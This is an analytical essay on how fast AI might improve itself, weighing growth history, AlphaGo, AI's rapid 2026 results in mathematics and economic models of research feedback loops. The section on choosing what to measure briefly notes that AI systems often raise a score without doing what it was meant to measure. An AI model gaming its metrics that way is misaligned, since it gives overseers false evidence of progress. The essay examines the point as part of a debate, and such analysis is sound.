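Some economists doubt that even modern growth is exponential. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That fits Garfinkel's picture of occasional changes better than it fits a smooth curve.

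World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The time that the next doubling takes depends on which past cases a forecaster uses:

| Cases used | Assumption | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Modern productivity | Output adds the same amount each year | 38 years |
| Recent growth in rich countries | World growth settles at 2.5% a year | 28 years |
| World output since 10,000 BC | Roodman's curve, with its limit in 2047 | 9 years |
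| Foraging, farming and two industrial phases | Hanson's second model, after a new mode begins | 2.6 weeks to 4 years |
| Brains, foraging, farming and industry | Hanson's preferred model, after a new mode begins | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The top and bottom figures in the table differ by a factor of more than 800. Better statistics would narrow the gap only slightly, because most of it comes from different choices about which cases to group together. A forecaster can make that choice only by asking what caused growth to accelerate and whether AI would cause it to accelerate again.

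### Technologies that jumped

A jump in a single technology is easier to check than a change in ancient growth, because engineers usually kept records. In 2020 AI Impacts published a survey of such jumps, measuring each by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, had arrived at once. Ten events clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. Because the researchers looked mostly at technologies that people already suspected of jumping, the survey shows that large jumps happen but not how often an ordinary technology has one.

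Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump because they were far more powerful than TNT, but even here the size of the jump depends on the measure. The Manhattan Project cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and Christiano argued that the first bombs did not give the United States much more destruction per dollar than ordinary ones. Nuclear weapons became a bargain only after more years and more spending. Yudkowsky had remarked earlier in the same exchange that there is surely some graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual.

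Other jumps mattered much less. The survey's ten include the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that was far larger than any ship before it. It lost money carrying passengers, and shipping went on much as before. Christiano thinks this is typical. He argues that new inventions tend to be poor at first, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was, and that by the time they are good enough to change the world, a whole industry is improving them step by step. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky offers Bitcoin as a counterexample, because nobody had a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions.

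### Did Go programs jump?

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Yudkowsky treats this as a real discontinuity in AI. Christiano thought people exaggerated the discontinuity, and he tried to estimate its size in his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky.

Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, a later version of AlphaGo, published in 2017, was about 3,200 points stronger than a leading program from 2012. That gain would have taken 16 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the program was 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of the gain came from running it on more hardware, and DeepMind's method of rating programs probably overstated the rest. Christiano first estimated the lead at about five years, but revised it to about ten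 after going through the numbers.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the scale afterwards because it made progress look smooth. Christiano answered that the graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. They disagreed less about chess, where programs have improved fairly steadily for decades. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would bend upwards a little at Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, and again when DeepMind took up the game, but he said he had no strong opinion.

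Ten years is a substantial jump, and Christiano's willingness to double his estimate counts in Yudkowsky's favour. But the jump is far short of the century that AI Impacts required for its ten largest cases. Christiano attributed it to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind, which left a lot of easy progress to be made. He expected fewer surprises of this kind in a field that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. This is plausible for improvements that come from more spending, but less plausible for an idea that every well-funded company has missed.

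Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it no bigger than others in 70 years of computing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that most innovation consists of many small steps. He cited records of the best locomotives, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. In the same interview, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then has made that estimate very hard to defend, so a record of small steps is evidently a poor guide to how many steps remain.

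Agreeing on the size of past jumps would not settle the argument, because the measure that improves smoothly may not be the one that matters. A system whose score rises by a steady one point a year can still go from useless to valuable in a single year. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's early language models had stayed close to the existing trend on a test of predicting text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have used the test to say at which score a model would become useful.

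### Speed without jumps, and jumps without speed

Long-run growth is evidence about the speed of an AI takeoff, whereas technologies such as AlphaGo are evidence about whether it would be discontinuous. Roodman's growth curve has no discontinuities, yet it rises faster than anything in modern experience. Even the Industrial Revolution is only a gentle ripple on his graph, which uses logarithmic scales on both axes. AlphaGo put Go programs a decade ahead without any visible effect on world output.

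World output is also a poor measure for detecting jumps. Hanson and Yudkowsky both observe that it combines so many activities that it will usually look smooth, whatever happens to any one of them. A sudden gain in AI ability might therefore not show up in economic statistics until much later.

The argument assumes that the acceleration seen in the growth record would carry over to AI. The most likely cause of that acceleration is a loop in which people produce ideas, ideas produce output and output produces more people. The last link has since broken, but AI could repair it. If a company can turn money into computers, and computers into workers who have ideas, extra output again leads to extra researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that this is enough for growth to accelerate in standard models, even if new ideas keep getting harder to find. This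 parallel is closer than the one with apes, because economists have identified the mechanism and AI would take over a specific part of it.

However, Hanson's numbers don't follow from the mechanism. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he estimates that manufacturing workers quickly could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". Quadrupling today's rate would cut the doubling time from 15 years to about four. He expects cheaper computers and faster innovation to raise growth further, but he doesn't calculate by how much. His doubling time of a few weeks comes entirely from the pattern of past speed-ups. Factories, power stations and mines take time to build, and any of them could keep the doubling time well above a few weeks.

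A takeoff in AI ability could also be much faster or slower than a takeoff in output. The historical loop depended on farms, families and whole economies, and a generation took 20 years or more. A software loop inside one company doesn't have to wait for a new generation of people and may not need new factories, so it could run much faster. But it also has far fewer sources of new ideas than an entire civilisation, so it could run out of easy improvements sooner. Ten thousand years of growth show that a loop of this general kind can accelerate for a long time, but not how long one round takes when the researchers are programs.

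## Testing the argument from AI's results in mathematics

Simulated brains, apes and ancient economies are all very different from the AI systems that people want to forecast. In 2026, a comparison with a much closer case, AI's progress in mathematics, became influential. AI had gone from failing at arithmetic to solving famous open problems, and some observers concluded that its ability to do AI research would improve in the same way.

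The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives the best-known version of this argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's chief scientist similarly thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI.

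### Three years in mathematics

By Patel's account, a leading model in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 models could solve barely any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. In September OpenAI announced that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

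Mathematicians describe the same rise. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) traces AI's progress from unreliable addition to major open questions in three years. Jeremy Avigad recalls in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that as late as January he was telling audiences AI had not had a substantial impact on the subject. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, who object to companies using mathematical problems as a benchmark but agree that AI can solve major problems in many fields.

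The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

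These results were also cheap. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. One of the papers made the first major progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced. By 27 November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the hypothesis itself among the problems resolved with AI.

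### Why AI research might follow

Patel thinks AI research shares two features with the kind of mathematics that AI does well. The first is that results can be checked automatically. A computer can check a proof, and a company can train a model with a new method and measure whether it improves. Automatic checking lets developers train AI on the task by rewarding success, without asking a person to judge each attempt.

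Second, much of the progress comes from persistence and from combining ideas from different fields. In May 2026 an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People had worked with square grids. The AI built a grid in a higher dimension and projected it onto the plane, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, credits such successes to "superhuman levels of patience" combined with wide technical knowledge.

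Companies can get this persistence by paying for more computing power. In *Noam Brown*, a 2026 interview with the OpenAI researcher of that name, Patel works out that about 10,000 copies of the model wrote 130 billion tokens in total to produce the fluid-flow result. He equates that output to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years.

Patel's example from AI research is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow and tended to let information from early words fade. A technique called attention lets a network draw directly on any earlier word, and Patel says many researchers had already seen that it could help with both problems. The 2017 paper dropped word-by-word reading and relied on attention throughout. The AI researcher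 Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have done this two years earlier, and Patel infers that an AI with enough patience and breadth would find such overlooked combinations quickly.

The example is plausible, but it relies on hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which of many half-tested ideas to combine, and the example leaves out the combinations that failed. A two-year lead also doesn't amount to acceleration, because if AI had found every important idea exactly two years early, the field would have run two years ahead of its actual history but at the same pace. For progress to keep speeding up, AI would have to keep shortening the time between ideas.

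### Choosing what to measure

On 24 November, Patel answered some of his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Cindy Wu had objected that he skipped the hardest part, which is defining a score that captures what someone wants before an AI can improve it. AI systems often find ways to raise a score without doing what it was meant to measure. Wu thinks that turning vague aims into good measures is most of the work of building general AI.

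Patel replies that good measures already exist, mainly held-out loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text excluded from its training. He also suggests testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He argues that real advances show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer's inventors wanted better translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images.

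Held-out loss is easy to check, and it has recently improved fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the loss doesn't measure a large part of what makes models useful. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. An AI researcher told only to reduce the loss would have had no reason to invent this stage.

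Patel's reply is therefore good for one stage of training but weaker for training as a whole. Using many measures helps because ten tests are harder to game than one. But people still have to notice when all ten leave out something important, such as whether the model can run a long project sensibly.

### How much of the progress came from data?

Another objection is that AI progress depends on data, which cleverer algorithms can't supply. Patel and Han (2026) provide evidence on this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They studied pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using recipes and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, using up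 to 10¹⁹ operations.

Patel and his colleagues couldn't compare the models by held-out loss, because the models were trained on different kinds of text. They instead used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and repeated training runs to reduce the noise. Held-out loss is the measure Patel prefers, so its unsuitability for his own study gives Wu's objection some support.

At the largest size, the newer data improved performance as much as using 12 times the computing power, and the newer designs as much as using 3.7 times. That is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from designs. The two gains were mostly independent, so the newer data helped old designs about as much as new ones. Adding the effect of the data to the effect of the design explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

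The result seems to weaken Patel's argument, since it gives the smaller share to inventions like the transformer. He replies that improving the data was work that ordinary machine-learning researchers do. In 2019 the standard public collection held about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. By 2025 researchers were filtering far larger collections with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt notes that automated researchers could test many such changes by training on different data and comparing the results.

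This reply works for filtering. It is less certain that AI could keep producing good new data once the best text on the internet has run out, and Patel and Han did not test AI-generated (synthetic) data. They also warn that their models were tiny. Training GPT-4 took about two million times as much computation as their largest runs, and big models may gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They think newer designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen in experiments with small models.

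### The price of an experiment

A proof needs only thought and checking, but a new training method has to be tried out. This objection is more serious the larger the trial has to be. A trial of 10¹⁹ operations would take an H100 chip running at full speed less than three hours, about as long as the average result in OpenAI's October release took. A run the size of GPT-4's would take the same chip more than 600 years.

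Some important ideas work at small scale. The larger model in the 2017 transformer paper took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, or about six hours on that chip. Suppose an AI tried every set of three techniques from a list of 100 known ones. That makes 161,700 trials, and a thousand chips could run them all at 10¹⁹ operations each in under three weeks. Any large AI company could run this kind of exhaustive search, which helps Patel's case.

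Small trials can mislead. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a new design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but by a factor of four at 10²⁵. A search through small trials would probably discard that design, and it would also keep some that stop helping at full size. Davidson agrees that this counts against an intelligence explosion. He thinks the effect is small, based on a guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

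Failed attempts also take more time and computing power in AI research than in mathematics. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 91% of its problems, but this hardly mattered because each failed attempt wasted only a few hours of thinking. If 91% of ideas for training large models fail, each failure can take weeks on thousands of chips. Computing power then limits how fast the work goes, however many AI researchers a company has.

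### Proof and judgment

Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), argues that AI has so far automated only one part of mathematics. Mathematics also requires asking the right questions and occasionally opening a new field, as Descartes did by joining geometry to algebra. There are more possible one-line mathematical statements than particles in the observable universe, so a machine that could prove any of them in a microsecond would still never reach the interesting ones by going through them all. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can choose good questions, and no good training data or checkable reward for teaching it to do so, but he adds that this could change very quickly.

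Patel accepts that progress has been uneven but draws the opposite lesson, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them by itself. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a method works, and it can profit from one that nobody understands.

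He is right about what companies value. But Ord compares choosing a question in mathematics to choosing a hypothesis in science, and AI researchers have to choose hypotheses too. People gave OpenAI's model its 4,000 problems, and other people had already picked out most of them as worth solving. Researchers looking for new training methods have no comparable list. An AI with poor judgment could make up for it by trying more ideas, but that is practical only while the trials are small.

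In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three AI developers discussed what could go wrong. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works elsewhere, said that weak judgment and poor self-checking still hold models back, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person a hundred times more productive. Beren Millidge described a pattern in which AI masters something everyone thought would change the world, such as chess or hard mathematics, but the effect is modest. He thought this was unlikely to continue indefinitely, because training on one kind of task already improves performance on others.

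### Applying the five questions

The rapid rise from barely useful to better than the best people is supposed to carry over from mathematics to AI research. Its cause in mathematics is fairly well understood, at least in outline. Companies combined models trained on a very wide range of text with large amounts of computing power and further training on problems whose answers a computer could check. They can apply all of this to AI research, and they will use the same models.

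The analogy with AI's results in mathematics is better grounded than those with apes or past economic growth. The record is recent and includes the number of failures, and a forecast based on it can be tested within a few years. Using it also doesn't require guessing whether a neural network resembles a brain or whether companies select for the same things as evolution.

The differences that could cancel the effect are mostly in how researchers test their ideas:

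| | Mathematics | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Test of success | A proof that a computer can check | A score that varies between runs |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Thinking | Thinking and an experiment |
| How a bad result gets through | The formal statement differs from the real problem | The gain disappears at full size, or the score misses what matters |
| Effect of success on the next AI system | Usually small | Direct |

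Choosing mathematics as the reference class also favours Patel's conclusion, because it is one of the fields where AI has done best. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. Some AI research is like proving theorems, and some is more like editing, where a person has to judge whether the result is good. The comparison is convincing for the first kind, such as speeding up a program or filtering text, but it is much weaker for deciding which large training run to pay for.

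AI went from bad arithmetic to proving famous theorems in three years, which shows that it can cross the human range in a difficult field very quickly. Patel expects automated research to fit as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, about six years' worth, into a single year. AI's record in mathematics doesn't support that figure, because a theorem about prime numbers does not normally help anyone train a better model. AI improved at mathematics while people still directed most AI research and companies kept buying more chips. Its success there is good evidence that AI could soon do much of the work of AI research, but it came without the feedback loop that would make progress accelerate.

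## Replacing the analogies with a model of the feedback loop

Writing the feedback loop as an equation makes it possible to ask precisely whether each improvement in AI would speed up the next, a question that a comparison with mathematics can't settle. Two quantities matter most: how much more research gets done when AI improves, and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Researchers still take some of the values they use from other industries.

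### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple model of the feedback loop in 1985, which Ord retells. The arithmetic is the same as in Chalmers's speed explosion. If human engineers double the speed of computers every two years until AI takes over their work and runs on the computers it designs, the doublings then take two years, one year, six months and so on. The whole series adds up to four years.

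The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed needn't double every time for the total time to stay finite. Suppose the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. If the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take less than 3.3 years. But if later generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, and so on, the total has no limit, and the first hundred rounds alone take more than ten years.

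The weak point is Solomonoff's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Chip makers have needed more and more engineers and money to maintain the pace of doubling.

### The growth equation

Many models of recursive self-improvement start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is some measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent, p, determines the shape of the curve. If p is one, doubling AI's ability doubles the speed of progress, and ability grows by the same percentage every year. If p is below one, the percentage falls over time. If p is above one, the percentage rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff's example has a growth exponent of two, because each doubling of ability takes half as long as the one before.

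Small differences in p have large effects, but they take time to appear. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Years | A if p = 0.8 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |

With p at 1.2, A becomes infinite after five years. But after one year the highest figure is only about a fifth above the lowest, and measurements of AI progress often have larger errors than that. Ord warns that near the threshold it will be extremely hard to tell from data which way things are going.

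As with the speed explosion, nobody means the infinity literally. The equation is useful if it fits much of the rise before some limit stops it, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until the food runs out.

### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation doesn't explain why p should have one value rather than another. For that, researchers borrow a second equation, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

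dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is its productivity. The other two terms describe obstacles:

- **λ (lambda)** allows for duplicated effort. It is at most one. At 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way.
- **β (beta)** is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, a doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about 30%.

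With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence of this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth required more and more research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it gets out of each chip, and let C be the computing power available. The supply of research labour is then C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

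dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power is fixed, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software adds researchers, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, but it also leaves fewer easy ideas to find, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The returns to software research are λ divided by β. Like the growth exponent, they have a threshold at one, but the two numbers are different. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are still 1.2 but the exponent is 1.05. With A and k starting at 1 as before, the first pair of values leads to infinity after 10 years and the second after 20. So the returns determine whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. The two numbers are easy to mix up because Ord writes the growth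 exponent as *r* and others use the same letter for the returns.

This model describes how many AI researchers a company can run, not how clever they are, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, though nobody has a good equation for that.

### Estimates of the returns

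Researchers estimate the returns from the past, when people did the work. If software efficiency and the research workforce both grew steadily, the returns are the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of the workforce. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method on several areas of software and got a range of 1 to 4. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with estimates by Davidson and Tom Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds Tadepalli's own:

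| Estimate by | Area | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

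Most of the central figures are above one, but only the language-model estimate by Ho and Whitfill has a range entirely above one. Two of the central figures are also below the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that underlies the tenfold speed-up Chan and colleagues describe.

Tadepalli's figure shows how these estimates work and where they are fragile. Software efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while staff at the leading AI companies rose about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives 1.07.

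The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates, and published estimates differ by a factor of about ten. The most relevant one measures how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, but it relies on a few open models over a short period. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This gives the figure some support, although GPT-2 was tiny by present standards.

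The staff figure may understate research effort, because companies also used much more computing power for experiments. If research effort including those experiments tripled each year, the same efficiency progress would put the returns at 0.84, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

### Rapid progress with returns below one

If returns are below one, progress slows over time, but it could start from such a high speed that takeoff is still rapid. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies a company's research labour by 1,000. Let λ be 0.5 and β 0.6, so that returns are 0.83, as in the chess estimate. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast. It then slows, but when software is 1,000 times as efficient, progress is still 16 times as fast as before automation. If efficiency had previously grown 2.5-fold a year, this thousandfold gain takes about four months instead of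 seven and a half years.

These numbers are invented, and the example ignores experiments and training time, which would both slow progress. But it shows that crossing the threshold matters less than people often assume. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, by contrast, progress accelerates very gently. Each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, raises the growth rate by about 5%.

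Ord similarly warns that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. But an improvement can't help with further research until someone has built, tested and started using the system that contains it. AI therefore improves in rounds, and Ord shows that improving in rounds changes which kinds of growth are possible.

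If every round takes the same time, only a limited number of rounds fit into four years, or any other finite period. Each round adds a finite amount of ability, so ability can't become infinite in that time. With a growth exponent of two, though, it still rises faster than any exponential curve.

Reaching a vertical limit would require infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite, and ability has to keep growing without bound. Ord proves that each condition is necessary and that together they are sufficient.

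Two of his examples show how strange this is. In the first, a loop's ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 8, then to 2,048, and then to a number 620 digits long. Its tenth round takes a tenth as long as the first, its hundredth a hundredth as long, and so on. This loop never reaches a vertical limit, because those times add up to infinity. In the second, a loop adds 1 to its ability in the first round, a half in the second, a third in the third, and so on. Its rounds shorten only slightly faster, with the *n*th round taking 1/*n*^1.01 of the first round's time, but it reaches a vertical limit after about 100 times the length of the first round.

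For a real takeoff, it matters more how short the rounds can get. Suppose the rounds in Solomonoff's example can't be shorter than three months:

| Round | Speed afterwards (start = 1) | Finished, with no floor | Finished, with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| 2 | 4 | Month 36 | Month 36 |
| 3 | 8 | Month 42 | Month 42 |
| 4 | 16 | Month 45 | Month 45 |
| 5 | 32 | Month 46.5 | Month 48 |
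| 6 | 64 | Month 47.3 | Month 51 |
| 9 | 512 | Month 47.9 | Month 60 |

Without the three-month floor, speed would become infinite at month 48. With it, computers are 32 times as fast by then and get 16 times faster every year afterward, compared with 1.4 times faster under the human engineers, so the takeoff is still very rapid. But if the floor were a year, speed would double once a year, only twice as often as before AI took over.

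Ord expects some limit on how short each round of improvement can get. A new method of making chips takes decades to develop, and a better way of pretraining a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, then settle into very fast exponential growth, and finally level off.

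Better software can shorten training itself, a possibility Eth and Davidson considered. But a company can't use the same gain for both faster training and a more able model. If a three-month training run becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally able model in six weeks or use the full three months to train a more able one. If it put every gain into speed, the rounds would quickly get shorter, but the models would get better only through improvements that don't rely on more training. Companies might divide their gains between the two, in which case training time would slow progress less than if it stayed fixed at three months, but more than the continuous equation implies.

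### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The derivation of the growth exponent includes research labour but omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could limit progress even with a very large number of AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far labour can replace computing power in AI research.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research labour and computing power for experiments are equally important at first, and a company multiplies its labour by 1,000 without buying more computing power. If the elasticity is 2, its research output rises about 270-fold. If it is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could make it fully double.

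The elasticity therefore changes the conditions for an explosion:

- **Above one:** the condition is the same as before, with returns to software research above one.
- **Exactly one:** labour's share of research output reduces the returns. If computing power accounts for 40% of output, returns of 1.5 effectively fall to 0.9.
- **Below one:** an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

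The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by shifting heavily from people to chips, the two are probably good substitutes. This approach gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, well above one.

But the models that companies train have also become much larger, so an experiment close to full size costs far more than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using the number of such experiments instead of raw computing power. The price of one experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments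 at all.

So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither answer is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong.

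One reply to the bottleneck argument is that better researchers need fewer large experiments, because they can discard bad ideas sooner and learn more from small trials. If a trial at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run 1,000 of them for the price of one full-size experiment. But a fixed advantage like this only raises output by a constant factor. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. The examples of methods that only work at scale suggest this is hard, though not that it's impossible.

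In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham review the possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing power for training. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A thousand students and one Alec Radford

Jones's equation also assumes that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research, because no number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

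An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit total output. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantities, but every task is indispensable. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, which raises total output tenfold but no further. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so the company gains no additional researchers.

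Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly, using METR's estimates of the task length, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds on half its attempts. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task below this length and none above it, and that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. If people were needed for 40% of the hours, the next doubling would reduce this to 16%.

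On these assumptions, the returns for capability are 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. This goes against a common intuition that the main obstacle to an explosion is what AI still can't do. It also explains why the outcome depends so much on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

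The overall result of 49% is the share of simulations in which both returns were above one. Tadepalli says this isn't a probability that an explosion will happen. The model has no limit on computing power for training or experiments, so if such a limit matters, 49% is too high. METR's tests are mostly self-contained software and research tasks with a clear way to score the result. If long research projects are harder for AI than their length suggests, the returns for capability are lower too.

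### Lambert's losses

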